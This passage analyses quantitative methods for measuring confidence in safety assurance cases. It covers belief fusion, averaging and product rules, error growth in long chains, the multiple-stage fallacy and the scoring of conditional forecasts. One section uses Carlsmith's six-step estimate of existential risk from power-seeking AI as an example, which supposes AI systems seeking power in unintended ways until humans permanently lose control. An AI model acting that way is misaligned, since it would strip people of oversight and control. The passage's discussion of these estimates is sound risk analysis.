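Graydon and Holloway supposed that a strong formal proof supports the software claim, with belief of 0.95, but that a test has failed, with disbelief of 0.95. Fusing the two gives the software claim belief and disbelief of 0.49 each, yet belief in the top claim is still 0.90. They then added a weak code inspection that found nothing wrong, with belief of 0.60 and uncertainty of 0.40. This raises belief in the software claim to 0.51 and in the top claim to 0.91, although nobody has found out why the test failed. A wrongly set compiler option, for example, could make the running program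 unsafe without changing the source code that the proof and the inspection examined.

Much of the high result comes from the OR, which means either the software or the interlock is enough to support the top claim. If the claim needs both, as the words "all causes" suggest, belief in it would be only about 0.40 after the failed test. But the inspection would still raise that belief slightly, because fusion treats a failed test as one opinion among several. Graydon and Holloway worry that a team could use the high result to justify not investigating the failure.

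### Averages hide doubts and products magnify them

A method by Ayoub and colleagues calculates support for the top claim by averaging the support for each hazard. With 21 hazards, support for the top claim is 0.80. If the proof for one hazard is worthless, support falls only to 0.77, because the other twenty hazards outweigh it. Graydon and Holloway then merged nineteen of the hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and reported that support fell to 0.08. This figure seems to be a slip, since it matches the sum over the three remaining hazards divided by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.56. The objection still holds in a milder form, because regrouping the hazards shouldn't move confidence from 0.77 to 0.56 either.

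Cyra and Górski's method has the opposite problem in arguments that need every premise, because it multiplies the confidence in each one. Graydon and Holloway tested it on an argument about twenty hazards, with certainty that four were under control, "very high" confidence about thirteen and "high" confidence about three. The method returned "very low" confidence that the system was safe. It gave the same result when nineteen hazards were certainly under control and there was almost no support for the claim that the twentieth was, although only the second system has an obvious gap.

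Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these techniques for decisions about critical systems without strong, direct evidence that typical analysts get trustworthy results from them. They don't claim that probability theory or related theories are wrong. They point out that few of the papers explain how to use the result to make a decision. If a method gives 80% confidence but no threshold for acceptance, a reader can't tell whether 80% is enough.

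### The same cases under newer methods

Nešić and colleagues applied their own method to the altered examples. This method counts only the case where every premise and inference rule holds. They started from an argument with 20 hazards.

| Change to the argument | Lowest confidence in the top claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| New evidence shows that one hazard is too frequent | 0.057 |
| The evidence for one hazard is missing | 0.057 |
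| The evidence for one hazard is missing, and there are only two hazards | 0.08 |
| There is little trust that the hazard list is complete | 0.063 |
| Evidence for 18 hazards is imperfect, but mostly very strong | 0.60 |
| Evidence for 18 hazards is imperfect, and mostly just strong | 0.19 |

A serious gap brings confidence close to zero, however many other hazards have good evidence, as Graydon and Holloway thought it should. But the formula is a product, and Nešić and colleagues represented each serious gap by changing a factor near 1 to 0.1, so each gap had to reduce the result to about a tenth of its earlier value.

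The last two rows depend on taking "very high" to mean 0.99 and "high" to mean 0.9. If the words had meant 0.9 and 0.8, the 0.60 would have been roughly 0.16. The 0.60 is also higher than the 0.56 for the unaltered argument, even though it is meant to represent a case with imperfect evidence. This is because the original argument gave the added hazards slightly less than 0.99 each.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples would never reach their calculation, because reviewers check the logic first and would reject a premise with very low confidence. For the incomplete hazard list, their formula multiplies the 90% for the known hazards by confidence in the list. This gives 76.5% with the original 85% and 89.9% with 99.9%. With Graydon and Holloway's 0.1%, it would give 0.09%. (Bloomfield and Rushby misquote that input as 0.01%, and so report 0.009%.)

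This answers the extreme cases well, but it works only if reviewers notice the gap and agree on how much doubt makes a premise unacceptable. The counterexamples don't test whether reviewers do either.

Bloomfield and Rushby's reply about redrawing the hazard list is weaker. Suppose two premises have confidence of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten narrower premises, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived and argue that a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole campaign. That is true of evidence, but engineers who have dealt with a broad hazard have dealt with every part of it, so confidence in each narrower claim should be at least 95%. A better answer is to use the weights in their own formula. If the ten parts share the original premise's weight, the average stays at 72.5%.

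Passing these tests shows that a method responds in the right direction to a handful of changes, but not that its level of confidence is right. Squaring every result of a method that passes would keep the results in the same order, but it would turn a confidence of 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25. Nešić and colleagues say that the final figure can be trusted only if the probabilities in the tables are reliable, and rerunning the examples can't show that they are.

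Graydon and Holloway suggest three tests that would reveal more:

- **Repeatability.** Different people who apply the method to the same argument should get similar results. This is necessary but not sufficient, because a method that always reports "medium" confidence is perfectly repeatable.
- **Tolerance of different drawings.** Two acceptable arguments for the same system should give similar results.
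- **Predictive power.** Systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents.

### What practitioners think

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who work with such cases. Thirteen had an unfavourable view of quantitative methods, one had a favourable view, and five had neither. Interviewees doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number" and that the results would be trustworthy. They also saw the extra effort these methods require as an important barrier.

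An earlier survey gives a very different impression. Nair and colleagues asked 21 safety experts whether their method would make assessments of evidence more accurate. Thirteen agreed or strongly agreed, and the other eight neither agreed nor disagreed. But these experts had just watched a presentation about the method, and Graydon and Holloway note that people in such surveys sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want. Neither the survey respondents nor the interviewees had data on accuracy, so the interviews are better evidence about whether safety teams would adopt these methods than about whether the methods work.

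Diemert's 2026 thesis turns the practitioners' complaints into requirements for a new method. People should be able to interpret its results and understand how it reaches them. The method should also allow nuanced reasoning, make clear when to stop, and require only reasonable effort. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) had already introduced the resulting method, which combines verbal levels of belief with expert-written rules.

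Certus takes only slightly less effort than the noisy-OR and noisy-AND models. For an argument of average published size, with software supplying most of the defaults, Diemert and Weber estimate 13 hours for Certus, 14 for the noisy models and 26 for the Dempster–Shafer rules. All three estimates use the same assumed times per decision. The main attraction of Certus is that an expert can read a rule and object to it, which is much harder to do with a link strength of 0.79.

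The thesis evaluates Certus through a case study and by checking how belief spreads through arguments of different shapes, how sensitive the results are, what kinds of reasoning the language can express and how the work scales. A trustworthy method should do well on all of these, but a method that does well could still produce confidence values that are too high. The thesis leaves further validation to future work.

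### Small errors in long chains

An error in one conditional is often harmless, but the same kind of error at every step may not be. In a chain of n steps where each claim is false if its premise is false, confidence in the top claim is the product of the positive conditionals. If each conditional is b times its correct value, the product is bⁿ times its correct value.

The table compares a shared bias, where every conditional is 5% too low, with independent errors that are typically 5% in either direction.

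| Steps | Shared bias: result too low by | Independent errors: typical error in the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 26% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 16% |
| 20 | 64% | 22% |

Independent errors at different steps partly cancel, so their combined effect grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. But an expert who is cautious at one step is likely to be cautious at the next, and a shared bias like this doesn't cancel. Asking more experts doesn't help if they all lean the same way.

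Negative conditionals above zero limit the damage. Suppose every step has conditionals of 0.95 and 0.50, and the expert gives 0.90 and 0.45 instead. Each step adds an error of 0.05 but passes on only 0.45 of the error from the step below, because 0.45 is the gap between the two conditionals. The total error can't exceed

0.05 / (1 − 0.45) = 0.09,

however long the chain is.

Each step in the chain passes on only 0.45 of any change in the evidence, so almost nothing is left after ten steps. Confidence in the top claim settles at about 0.91 whether the evidence is excellent or worthless. Graydon and Holloway found the same fault in the hazard-list example. A long chain can't be both sensitive to its evidence and robust to biased conditional probabilities, which is a good reason to keep chains short.

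### One chain, many answers

Few safety arguments have had many people answer the same conditional questions, but one about AI risk comes close. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith splits the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps are true. The argument concerns highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the world well enough to gain power over it.

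| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with very damaging results | 65% | 14% |
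| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Reviewers who went through the same six steps reached very different totals. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, arrived at 77% or more, while the philosopher David Thorstad's total was far below 0.01%. A group of superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave a lower overall estimate than Carlsmith.

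Soares's total is 15 times Carlsmith's original one, though their estimates differ by an average factor of only 1.57 per step. Most of the gap comes from the third and fifth steps, which Carlsmith put at 40% each and Soares at 95% or more. The chain is useful here because the two of them can see which steps to argue about.

The technique has poor repeatability, though. By Graydon and Holloway's standard, it isn't measuring confidence if its results vary this much depending on who uses it. Members of a safety team would probably agree more closely because they share test records and a definite design, whereas Carlsmith's reviewers were judging technology that didn't exist yet. But an argument about a new kind of system could include some steps that are just as open to disagreement.

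### Do more steps push the answer too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a common error he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists many things that must all happen, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a tiny number. His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. At 50% per stage, Trump's chance was about 2%, but he won the nomination. His win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the calculation shows how the error could arise.

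First, people may not really suppose that the earlier stages have happened. Imagine that a candidate is either strong, with a 90% chance at every stage, or weak, with a 10% chance, and that the two are equally likely. Judged separately, each stage has a probability of 50%, and six of them multiply to 1.6%. The true chance of surviving all six is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 27%.

Someone who conditions properly would give 50% for the first stage, 82% for the second and about 90% for each later stage, because each success is evidence that the candidate is strong. In a safety argument, the corresponding hidden factor might be the team's competence.

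People may also avoid numbers close to 1. If ten steps should each get 0.99 but a cautious expert gives each 0.95, the product is 0.60 instead of 0.90. The list of steps may also leave out other routes to the same outcome, which amounts to setting a negative conditional (the probability of the outcome if a step does not hold) to zero when it should be higher.

The chain rule is still exact for any number of steps if the conditional probabilities are right. A single overall judgment has biases too, since people often find a detailed story more believable than its parts justify. Splitting the argument into steps can correct that. A long argument may also warrant a low probability because it depends on many uncertain claims.

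A sensible check is to compare the expert's overall probability for the claim with the product of the conditional probabilities. The expert gives the overall probability before seeing the product, and the analyst asks about any large difference. The expert can also estimate the probability that the claim is false, by listing the ways it could be false and how likely each one is. If the probabilities that the claim is true and that it is false don't add up to about 1, at least one of them needs revising.

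Whether it is worse for the product of the estimated probabilities to be too low or too high depends on the conclusion. A safety case concludes that a system is safe, so a product that is too low makes the team more cautious than it needs to be. Carlsmith's chain ends in a catastrophe, so a product that is too low would make the danger look smaller than it is.

### Scoring conditionals against outcomes

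Weather forecasters learn how good their probabilities are by comparing them with the next day's weather. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If an expert gives a component a 90% chance of working once it passes its tests, and it never passes, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast. The forecasting website Metaculus therefore annuls conditional questions whose condition fails.

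The studies that Graydon and Holloway reviewed contain no such scores. They found only two empirical assessments, Nair's survey and Cyra and Górski's experiment, which compared calculated results with students' opinions. The oesophageal cancer network was better tested, because its developers compared its output with real patients' records, but that comparison doesn't score the individual answers.

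Most conditional probabilities in a safety case would be very hard to score against outcomes. A team that finds a false premise normally repairs the system or the argument, so nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Some claims can never be confirmed. For example, years without an accident can't prove that a hazard list is complete, although an accident can reveal that it isn't. Graydon and Holloway add that accidents are rare and safety arguments are usually confidential, so outsiders can't easily collect enough cases.

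Checking high probabilities also takes many cases. To be 95% confident that claims of a certain kind are true at least 99% of the time, someone would have to check 299 independent claims and find no false ones. For a rate of at least 95%, they would have to check 59. A project that builds one system gets only one outcome, and a good outcome is about as likely whether the right figure was 0.95 or 0.99.

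Some elicited probabilities can still be checked. Engineers can plant known faults in software and count how many a test suite misses, which checks the pass rates behind a conditional probability. Experts can also predict results the project will soon have, such as whether an independent review will find a serious fault in a component that passed its tests. Over many components, these predictions would show whether an expert tends to be overconfident. They would be weaker evidence of how well the same expert judges a claim near the top of the argument, where the questions are broader and may never be answered.
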